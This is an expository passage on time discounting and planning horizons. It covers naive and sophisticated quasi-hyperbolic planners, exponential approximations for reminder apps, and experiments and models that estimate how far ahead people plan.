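Researchers distinguish a naive planner, who expects to follow the current plan, from a sophisticated one, who correctly predicts what they will do later. Suppose a household with β = 0.8 and δ = 1 has a leaking pipe. The repair takes effort worth 10 on any day, and each day of delay causes damage worth 1. Today, the household values the loss at 10 if it repairs the pipe now and at 0.8 × 11 = 8.8 if it repairs the pipe tomorrow. A naive household therefore puts the repair off until tomorrow, and does the same every day.

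A sophisticated household knows that it may put the repair off again. Waiting is worthwhile if the repair will happen within two days (0.8 × 12 = 9.6), but not if it will happen in three (0.8 × 13 = 10.4). One stable pattern is to be willing to repair the pipe on every third day, so it leaks for at most two extra days.

Frederick and colleagues report O'Donoghue and Rabin's result that severe procrastination cannot occur with complete sophistication, but can occur if the person is even slightly naive. In the leaking pipe example, suppose the household believes that its β will be 0.85 in future. It then expects that its later self would accept a one-day delay but not a two-day delay, because 0.85 × 12 is 10.2. So it always expects the repair to happen within two days, which is soon enough to justify waiting today, and it never calls the plumber. O'Donoghue and Rabin also found that an extra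 option can make procrastination worse. Someone who would have spent half an hour tidying the garage shelves may do nothing if they could also spend a day cleaning the whole garage, because they keep planning to do the bigger job.

Foresight can also do harm when the activity is pleasant. Suppose a bottle of wine is worth 10 this year, 15 next year, 23 in the third year and 35 in the fourth, when the owner must drink it. The owner has β = 0.6 and δ = 1. A naive owner waits in the first two years, because the 35 seems worth 21, and drinks the wine in the third. An owner who foresees drinking it in the third year values waiting in the second at only 13.8 (0.6 × 23), and so would drink it then for 15. An owner who foresees that too values waiting in the first year at only 9 (0.6 × 15), and drinks the wine immediately for 10. *General Optimal Stopping without Time Consistency* (2026) finds the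 sophisticated solution to a broad class of stopping problems by repeating naive solutions in this way.

This owner would benefit from commitment and would gladly have a friend lock the bottle away until the fourth year. A planner with a rolling cutoff may also want to commit, but to taking the smaller, earlier reward. When the 100 is nine days away and the 110 is ten, this planner would pay almost 100 to keep themselves from waiting for the 110.

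A person's choices may not reveal which kind of discounter they are. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov, 2020) studies sophisticated planners with quasi-hyperbolic weights. Choice data can give a precise estimate of the product βδ, but usually not of β and δ separately. A person with β = 0.8 and δ = 0.95 trades off today against tomorrow exactly as an exponential discounter with δ = 0.76 does, and only choices that depend on later periods can distinguish the two. Abbring and colleagues suggest looking for reversals, or for people who willingly restrict their later choices.

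### When an exponential model can stand in for a hyperbolic person

Hyperbolic discounting is awkward to compute with, so a designer may want to know whether an exponential model of a hyperbolic person is good enough. Moore, Nofshin and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Hyperbolic Discounting Matters for Reinforcement Learning Interventions*, answer this for one kind of program, such as an app that encourages someone to do physiotherapy when they are tempted to watch television. The app can send a reminder that briefly makes the person more farsighted, and it has to predict when they would otherwise choose television. Missing a necessary reminder is worse than sending an unnecessary one.

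Moore and colleagues show that an app that assumes exponential discounting with δ = 1/(1 + κ) never misses a necessary reminder. Suppose the distraction is d steps away and the goal is n steps further. A hyperbolic person gives the goal (1 + κd)/(1 + κ(d + n)) times the weight of the distraction. This ratio is lowest at d = 0, where it equals 1/(1 + κn). The ratio in the app's model is 1/(1 + κ)^n, which is never higher than this minimum because (1 + κ)^n is at least 1 + κn. So whenever the person would choose the distraction, the app predicts it.

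This δ gives the exponential model the hyperbolic person's impatience at delay 0, which is their highest. With κ = 0.2 it is 0.833. In the choice between 100 and 110, the app would correctly predict that the person takes the 100 when it is up to four days away, but would wrongly predict the same at six days or more, when the person would wait. Another common substitute, δ = e^(−κ), is 0.819 here. It is also safe, but with it the app sends more unnecessary reminders. The gap between the two values is wider at κ = 1, where they are 0.5 and 0.37.

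The same method is not useful for a person with a cutoff. They give no weight to anything after the last period that counts, so the only exponential model that never misses a reminder has δ = 0.

The proof assumes that the results of actions are certain, that the steps towards the goal cost nothing, that the person does not choose at random and that a reminder works as well as possible. Moore and colleagues relaxed these assumptions in simulations with 1,000 random environments of 8 to 20 states, in which the app had to learn how the environment worked. The app did better with the exponential model than with an approximation of the true hyperbolic weights. The hyperbolic model predicted people's valuations more accurately, but it was sensitive to mistakes about the environment and missed more of the reminders that mattered. When the app knew the environment, the hyperbolic model performed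 as well as an app with full information, so the exponential model's advantage comes from the app having little data.

The simulated people also never changed their plans. Moore and colleagues left out preference reversals because including them would require people who replan at every step, and the researchers do not know whether an app with an exponential model could plan commitments for such people. The exponential stand-in predicts which reward a person will choose from where they are now, but with a fixed δ it cannot predict that the person will later change their mind simply because time has passed.

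## How far ahead people look, in experiments and surveys

Someone who turns down an option that would have paid off two moves later may not have looked that far ahead, or may have looked and disliked the risk. Hey and Knoll (2006), in *How Far Ahead Do People Plan?*, avoided this ambiguity by using decision trees in which planners and non-planners make different choices whatever their attitude to risk.

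### Decision trees that reveal planning

In these trees, a person chooses between two options, then a random move follows with equal chances either way, and this repeats until a payment at the end. The logic is easiest to see in a shorter tree with two choices, which *Do People Plan?* (Bone, Hey and Suckling, 2006) used in a related experiment. Each option in the second choice gives one of two payments, in pounds, with equal chances.

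| First choice | Random move | Second choice, option A | Second choice, option B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | 8 or 13 | 16 or 8 |
| Up | Down | 6 or 20 | 6 or 18 |
| Down | Up | 15 or 17 | 2 or 4 |
| Down | Down | 20 or 8 | 8 or 0 |

A person who ignores the second choice sees eight equally likely payments on each side. They average 11.88 for Up and 9.25 for Down, so Up looks better. A planner realises that they will take the better option at the second choice, so Up leads to 16, 8, 6 or 20, an average of 12.50, and Down leads to 15, 17, 20 or 8, an average of 15. The planner therefore chooses Down. Attitudes to risk do not matter, because when each side's payments are ranked from highest to lowest, the better side's payment is at least as high at every rank in both comparisons.

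Hey and Knoll's trees had three choices and 64 possible payments. One route was best for people who planned to the end, another looked best to those who planned one choice ahead, and a third looked best to those who did not plan at all. Each of the 92 participants had four attempts at the same tree and received the payment from one attempt picked at random. Allowing for mistakes, Hey and Knoll estimated that 58.2 percent planned to the end, 41.7 percent did not plan, and almost nobody planned just one choice ahead.

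In the version that separated all three groups, people took the full planner's route on 65 of 184 attempts, the non-planner's on 44 and the one-step planner's on 26. They also took a route that suited none of the groups 27 times, so mistakes alone could explain the 26 one-step routes. Hey and Knoll say that planners carry out their plans almost perfectly while non-planners struggle to follow any rule. Their best-fitting model does not show this difference, because it gives both groups the same error rates of about 10 percent at the first choice, 29 percent at the second and 11 percent at the third.

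Bone and colleagues found less planning. Their 55 individual participants made the right first choice on 34 percent of attempts, although 97 percent of their second choices were right. Random guessing would have made 50 percent of first choices right, so carelessness alone cannot explain the result. Twenty-three participants never made the right first choice, and 7 always did. They estimated that 28 percent of people intended to choose correctly.

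Another 45 people had to commit to their second choice when they made the first. They did no better, at 33 percent, although their results improved slightly with practice. Bone and colleagues suggest that committing didn't help because participants had to work out only the second choices on the side they picked, not those on the side they rejected. In 26 pairs, one person made the first choice and a partner who received the same payment made the second, and 31 percent of first choices were right.

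Repetition may partly explain the difference between 58 and 28 percent. Hey and Knoll's participants saw the same tree four times and could keep notes on it, while Bone and colleagues changed the payments for every attempt.

These experiments measure how many of their own later choices people plan, not how much weight they give to later periods. Participants received all their money at the end of the session, so there was nothing to discount, and even the non-planners took the final payments into account. A non-planner resembles someone who plans only one choice and uses a crude terminal value, the average of everything that could follow.

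### Saving over a short life

Saving experiments estimate a cutoff more directly. Carbone and Infante (2014), in *The Effect of a Short Planning Horizon on Intertemporal Consumption Choices*, had 30 students play a five-period "life" five times. In each period, a student received tokens, converted some into money and saved the rest at 40 percent interest. Each extra token converted in a period brought less money than the one before, and tokens left after the fifth period were worthless.

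Carbone and Infante estimated each student's horizon by calculating the best spending path for every horizon from one to five periods and picking the path closest to the student's actual spending. One group of students received 10 tokens every period. The first-period spending that each horizon implies for this group, calculated from the experiment's formula for converting tokens into money, is as follows:

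| Planning horizon, in periods | Tokens spent in the first period |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 8.6 |
| 3 | 7.4 |
| 4 | 6.3 |
| 5 | 5.4 |

The average estimated horizon in this group was always significantly shorter than five periods. The same was true of a group whose income was either 5 or 15 tokens, with equal chances that participants knew. Carbone and Infante kept the life short to give people a better chance of finding the best plan. Earlier experiments with lives of 25 and 60 periods had also found short horizons, which varied a lot from person to person.

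Students who did not know the chances of a high income seemed to look further ahead than the others. In the first three rounds, their average horizon did not differ significantly from five periods on one of the two measures. Yet they generally fell slightly further short of the best possible result. Carbone and Infante suspect that the method gives the wrong horizon for people who save most of their tokens at the start. In the table, a student who saves all 10 tokens is closest to a horizon of five but further from the best plan than a student who spends all 10.

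A short horizon also cannot be the main reason for the losses among students with a steady income. A person who never looked ahead would spend all 10 tokens in every period and score 14.2, against a maximum of 15.1. The students averaged only 13.0, 13.4 and 14.0 in the first three rounds, so they must have made other mistakes, such as saving too much or spending erratically. In the last two rounds they averaged 14.7 and 14.4.

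### Reading a discount factor as planning depth

Other researchers describe limited foresight with a discount factor. In *Approximate planning in spatial search*, Kryven, Yu and colleagues (2024) asked people to find the exit hidden in each of a series of mazes in as few steps as possible. The exit was equally likely to be under any black tile, and all the tiles in a "room" were revealed when a person came within sight of it.

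In their main model, a person estimates the number of steps each route will take and multiplies the steps that follow each further search by δ. Just as δ can stand for the chance that a lease continues after each period, here it can stand for the chance that the planner keeps thinking after each stage. A low δ therefore means shallow planning, not necessarily impatience.

In the first experiment, 116 people searched 40 mazes. The predictions of a version of this model that also allowed for errors in judging numbers correlated at 0.81 with the share of people choosing each route first, against 0.49 for a model of perfect planning. In one maze, two rooms of six tiles were equally far away, one compact and one long. A perfect planner has no preference, because the total expected walk is the same in either order. A discounter goes to the compact room first, since the longer walk inside the other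 room then counts less. The maze appeared twice, once rotated, and 71 and 68 percent of people went to the compact room first.

However, a planner with a fixed cutoff who counted only the first room would also prefer the compact one. Kryven and colleagues did not test a model with a fixed cutoff, so their results support limited planning in general more than discounting in particular.

Decision times support this interpretation of δ. In a second experiment, 100 people searched 23 larger mazes. Those with a higher fitted δ took longer over their first move and less time over later ones, as people would if they planned at the start and then followed the plan. According to the fitted relationship, a person with δ = 1 spends about half a second longer on the first move than one with δ = 0. But the model that best matched people's first choices in these mazes had no discount factor and instead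 assumed that people misjudge probabilities.

*Humans Can Adopt Optimal Discounting Strategy under Real-Time Constraints* (Schweighofer, Shishida and colleagues, 2006) compared the exponential and hyperbolic rules. Men chose repeatedly between 5 yen after a short wait and 20 yen after a longer one. The waits varied from trial to trial, and the men judged them from how much of a pattern was still blank. The total time was fixed at 1,050 seconds, so each second of waiting left less time to earn more.

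The exponential rule fitted the choices of the 20 men in the analysis better than the hyperbolic rule, and a more flexible formula classified 14 of them as purely exponential. The average fitted δ was 0.77 per second, a decay rate of 0.26, close to the 0.25 that Schweighofer and colleagues calculated would earn the most money. At the fitted rate, a person should take the 20 yen if the wait is no more than about 5.3 seconds longer than the wait for the 5 yen, however long the shorter wait is. A hyperbolic discounter would accept a longer extra wait when both waits were long.

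This result shows that people can adapt to a task, but it does not give a general δ. At 0.77 per second, a reward a minute away would be worth practically nothing. People who did not discount at all but knew how much they could earn each second would also accept a fixed number of extra seconds. The fitted factor may therefore measure what a second is worth in this task. It is even harder to apply to other decisions than the weekly factor of 0.90 that Yao and colleagues estimated for phone customers.

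### Impatience that depends on the question

Most evidence for hyperbolic discounting comes from questions about money at different dates. *Interpreting Time Horizon Effects in Inter-Temporal Choice* (Dohmen, Falk and colleagues, 2012) tests whether the answers depend on which dates researchers compare, using interviews with two representative samples of adults in Germany, one of 500 people and one of 1,503. Participants chose between a fixed early payment and a series of larger later ones. About one in seven people in the smaller sample and one in nine in the larger were paid for one of their choices.

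In the smaller sample, the early payment was 100 euros and everyone answered for three periods. The median person wanted 119 euros to wait from now until month 6, 120 to wait from month 6 until month 12, and 129 to wait from now until month 12. These amounts imply annual rates of 38, 40 and 27 percent. A researcher who had asked about only two of the periods would have reached a different conclusion depending on which two they chose.

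| Periods compared | Annual rates | Apparent result |
|---|---|---|
| Months 0–6 and 0–12 | 38% and 27% | Impatience falls with delay, as under the hyperbolic rule |
| Months 0–6 and 6–12 | 38% and 40% | Impatience is about constant, as under the exponential rule |
| Months 6–12 and 0–12 | 40% and 27% | Impatience rises with delay |

Dohmen and colleagues note that most studies had compared periods that both start today, as in the first row, and usually found falling impatience. The larger sample gave a similar pattern with other dates. People wanted about the same rate to wait one month whether the month started now or a year later, but a much lower rate to wait a whole year.

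No weight rule w(k) can produce all three median answers if people value money in proportion to its amount. The answers for the two half-years imply that a payment loses 16 percent of its value over the first six months and about 17 percent over the next six, which gives a payment a year away a weight of 0.70. The answer for the full year implies 0.78. This problem affects exponential discounting, hyperbolic discounting and cutoffs, because each assigns a single weight to a given delay. A rolling cutoff has a further problem, because someone whose cutoff fell between 6 and 12 months would wait six months for any extra amount but would not wait a year for any sum.

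A person with the median answers could lose money without any time passing. They would exchange 140 euros in a year for 118 in six months, because they would want about 142 to wait the extra six months. They would then exchange the 118 for 100 today, and the 100 for 130 in a year, which would leave them 10 euros worse off.

Among people whose answers Dohmen and colleagues could classify, about 11 percent had constant impatience, 12 percent falling and 11 percent rising. The other 65 percent fitted none of these patterns. When the researchers allowed for large errors by treating rates as equal if they differed by up to 15 percentage points, the share with constant impatience rose to 39 percent, but 46 percent still fitted none.

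Treating the payments as an investment would not explain why the three rates differed, because people would then have wanted the market interest rate for every period. People may have cared especially about immediate rewards, but the early payments arrived by post up to two days later. If that was too late to count as immediate, the three rates should have been equal. Diminishing utility of money could explain the gap only if people were about 50 times as averse to risk as lottery experiments suggest.

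Dohmen and colleagues suggest that people may discount according to the length of the wait, regardless of when it starts. Ebert and Prelec's formula can represent this if k stands for the length of the wait. With b at about 0.55, doubling the wait from six months to a year makes the logarithm of the weight only about 1.5 times as large, which matches the median answers. Such a person would not change their mind as the two dates approached, because the wait between them stays the same. Alternatively, people may not use weights and may instead compare options by rules of thumb, such as ignoring a difference in dates that seems small.

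The type of discounting did little to predict behaviour outside the experiment, such as smoking, saving and overdrawing a bank account. A person's average impatience over all three periods predicted it better. The questions therefore seem to measure part of how people treat the future outside the experiment, even though how impatience changes with delay may depend on the question.

### Asking people about their horizon

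Financial surveys typically ask people directly for a single planning horizon for "saving and spending", and researchers use the answer to predict outcomes such as whether a person has a retirement account. Bruine de Bruin, Chin and colleagues (2025), in *Everything in Its Own Time*, questioned this practice with three surveys across the United States.

In the first survey, the median horizon was shorter for saving and spending than for retirement finances. In the second, it was shorter for spending than for saving. In the third, horizons were shortest for spending, then longer for saving, investing and retirement, in that order. Short horizons often predicted financial outcomes better than long ones. In the third survey, a person's short and long horizons may each have added information that the other lacked.

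The same person may budget for this month and save for a date thirty years away, so a model that gives each household a single cutoff simplifies a good deal. Bruine de Bruin and colleagues point out that money spent on one purpose is not available for others, which may be why surveys assume one horizon. People who keep separate horizons could make conflicting choices, because a plan for the month does not account for the saving that retirement requires.

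A reported horizon also does not show how people weight the periods inside it. Someone who answers "the next year" might weight twelve months equally and ignore all later ones. A person with a monthly δ of 0.9 might give the same answer, because the first twelve months carry 72 percent of the total weight.

### Models that limit depth

Some studies use people's choices over many steps to estimate how far ahead they plan. In *Prospective Optimization with Limited Resources*, disks of different sizes scroll down a touch screen, and a person repeatedly touches one of two neighbouring disks, scoring more for a larger one. The researchers estimated each person's planning depth by finding the depth at which an ideal player's choices best matched theirs. People who planned further ahead recalculated their route less often, and people planned further when the task was easier. A rolling cutoff may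 therefore depend on the effort available, as it does in Cottle Hunt and colleagues' model of retirement saving.

In *Heuristic pruning of decision trees at low probabilities and probability discounting* (Sass, Gönner and colleagues, 2025), 57 younger and 50 older adults steered a spaceship between planets that added or used up fuel. Each of the 140 problems allowed three moves, and some moves could go wrong. Both groups tended to plan fewer than three steps ahead, and the older adults planned less far ahead than the younger ones. In the best-fitting model, people also ignored unlikely outcomes and undervalued uncertain ones. Ignoring an outcome with a 5 percent chance saves effort and loses little, so limiting depth is only one of several shortcuts. The model did not discount fuel that arrived later.

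*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) directly compares a depth limit with long-run discounting. The study used recordings of 52 people crossing a simulated road on foot and 47 people overtaking cars on a simulated highway. A program inferred from the recordings what rewards people seemed to be pursuing, then predicted their actions in new episodes.

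| Model | Actions predicted correctly, crossing | Actions predicted correctly, highway |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited future, δ = 0.99 | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| One fixed depth | 61.0% | 65.4% |
| Depth that varies with the situation | 64.7% | 71.8% |

The fixed depth was 5 steps in the crossing task and 12 steps, or 2.4 seconds, on the highway. The model with varying depth used a mixture of depths from 2 to 10 steps for the crossing and 12 to 24 for the highway. All the depth-limited models also had a learned terminal value.

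Limited depth predicted people better, but the comparison favoured it because Kim and colleagues fixed δ at 0.99 instead of fitting it. That gives an effective horizon of 100 steps, or 20 seconds on the highway. A fitted δ of about 0.92 would give an effective horizon of 12 steps and might have closed some of the gap. The learned terminal value also makes the depths harder to interpret. If it were perfect, planners of every depth would act alike, so differences between depths come partly from errors in estimating it. On the highway, the estimated change in a person's depth near other cars varied a lot between training runs. A program that copied people's actions without inferring rewards predicted them better than all three models, at 69 and 79 percent.

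Kim and colleagues also cite a route-choice study using Google Maps data, in which a rolling horizon of ten steps predicted routes at least as well as an unlimited one. Including steps beyond the tenth added little to the predictions, which is a weaker finding than that people look only ten steps ahead.

### Telling depth, discounting and error apart

Short planning depth, a low δ and random error can all lead someone to take a small reward now and miss a larger one later. Suppose a person chooses 10 points now over 15 points three steps from now. They may have a cutoff of 3, which leaves the 15 outside the plan. They may have δ = 0.8, which makes the 15 worth 7.7. Or they may count every step in full and choose the 10 by mistake.

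Other offers can distinguish the three. The last column of the table is for a person who counts every step in full and chooses the later reward with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d/10)), where d is the later reward minus the present one, in points.

| Offer | Cutoff of 3 | δ = 0.8 | Full planning with errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 now or 15 after three steps | Now | Now | Later, 62% of the time |
| 10 now or 30 after three steps | Now | Later | Later, 88% of the time |
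| 10 now or 15 after two steps | Later | Now | Later, 62% of the time |
| 15 now or 10 after three steps | Now | Now | Later, 38% of the time |

Raising the later reward changes the discounter's choice but not the choice of the person with a cutoff. Bringing the reward inside the cutoff changes the second person's choice but not the discounter's. The last offer detects errors, because nobody who prefers more points sooner should wait for fewer. Real people probably combine a limit on depth with some discounting and some error, so an experiment needs many such offers for each person. For example, *Shorter planning depth and higher response noise during sequential decision-making* reports that older adults planned less far ahead and chose more randomly, and Sass and colleagues replicated both findings. A researcher who left error out of the model could mistake some of the randomness for shallow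 planning.

Averages over a group can also mislead. If everyone has a cutoff, and the cutoffs vary across people like the lengths of the random lease, the group as a whole looks like an exponential discounter even though nobody in it discounts. Hey and Knoll's participants fell into two groups, and an average depth would have described neither.

Researchers also need to know what the rewards are worth to people. Abbring and colleagues prove that, under quasi-hyperbolic discounting, for any β and δ a researcher picks, some set of utilities reproduces the observed choices exactly. The same holds for exponential discounting. Laboratory experiments avoid this problem by stating the payments. Kim and colleagues had to infer the rewards together with the depth, so their depth estimates are less certain than those from Hey and Knoll's trees.

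A single model can include all the explanations at once. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) does this for language models playing games, using a discount factor, a probability of planning only one step ahead and a measure of choice errors. Abels and colleagues note that planning one step ahead is the same as δ = 0. Choices can therefore distinguish a short horizon from discounting only when some people look a few steps ahead.

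Even with well-chosen offers, a fitted δ could reflect either a dislike of waiting or difficulty planning. Experimenters could separate these by varying the delay and the number of choices independently. A long delay before payment, with no extra choices, should matter to an impatient person but not to a patient one who finds planning hard. Adding choices without adding time should matter only to the person who finds planning hard.

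Sadeghiyeh, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Temporal discounting correlates with directed exploration but not with random exploration*, show why the distinction matters. They measured the impatience of 82 students with 27 questions, such as whether they would prefer $11 today or $30 in a week. The students also played two slot machines. After four compulsory plays, they had either one or six free plays. Trying the less familiar machine is more useful with six free plays, because the player has time to use what they learn.

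Sadeghiyeh and colleagues measured how much more often each student chose the less familiar machine with six plays left than with one. Less patient students showed a smaller increase, as theory predicts. But this relationship came mainly from games with one play left, in which there was no future to discount. Less patient students were more drawn to the less familiar machine in those games, which made their increase smaller. The questions used to measure patience may have also measured a taste for uncertain options. On average, students chose the less familiar machine 51 percent of the time with one play left and 55 percent with six, a difference that could be due to chance.

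A version of the experiment with more game lengths, such as 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 plays, would test for a cutoff. Someone with a cutoff of 4 plays should behave the same with 8 or 16 plays left as with 4, while a discounter's behaviour should keep changing by smaller and smaller amounts as the number of plays left grows.

Researchers can also record which information people look at. Hey and Knoll's participants had to click on a payment to see it, so a person who never opened the payments on one side of a decision tree cannot have planned around them. Kim and colleagues propose putting the same person under time pressure to see whether their estimated planning depth falls. To distinguish planning depth from impatience, the experimenter could also ask that person questions about delayed payments on the same day, with no time limit.
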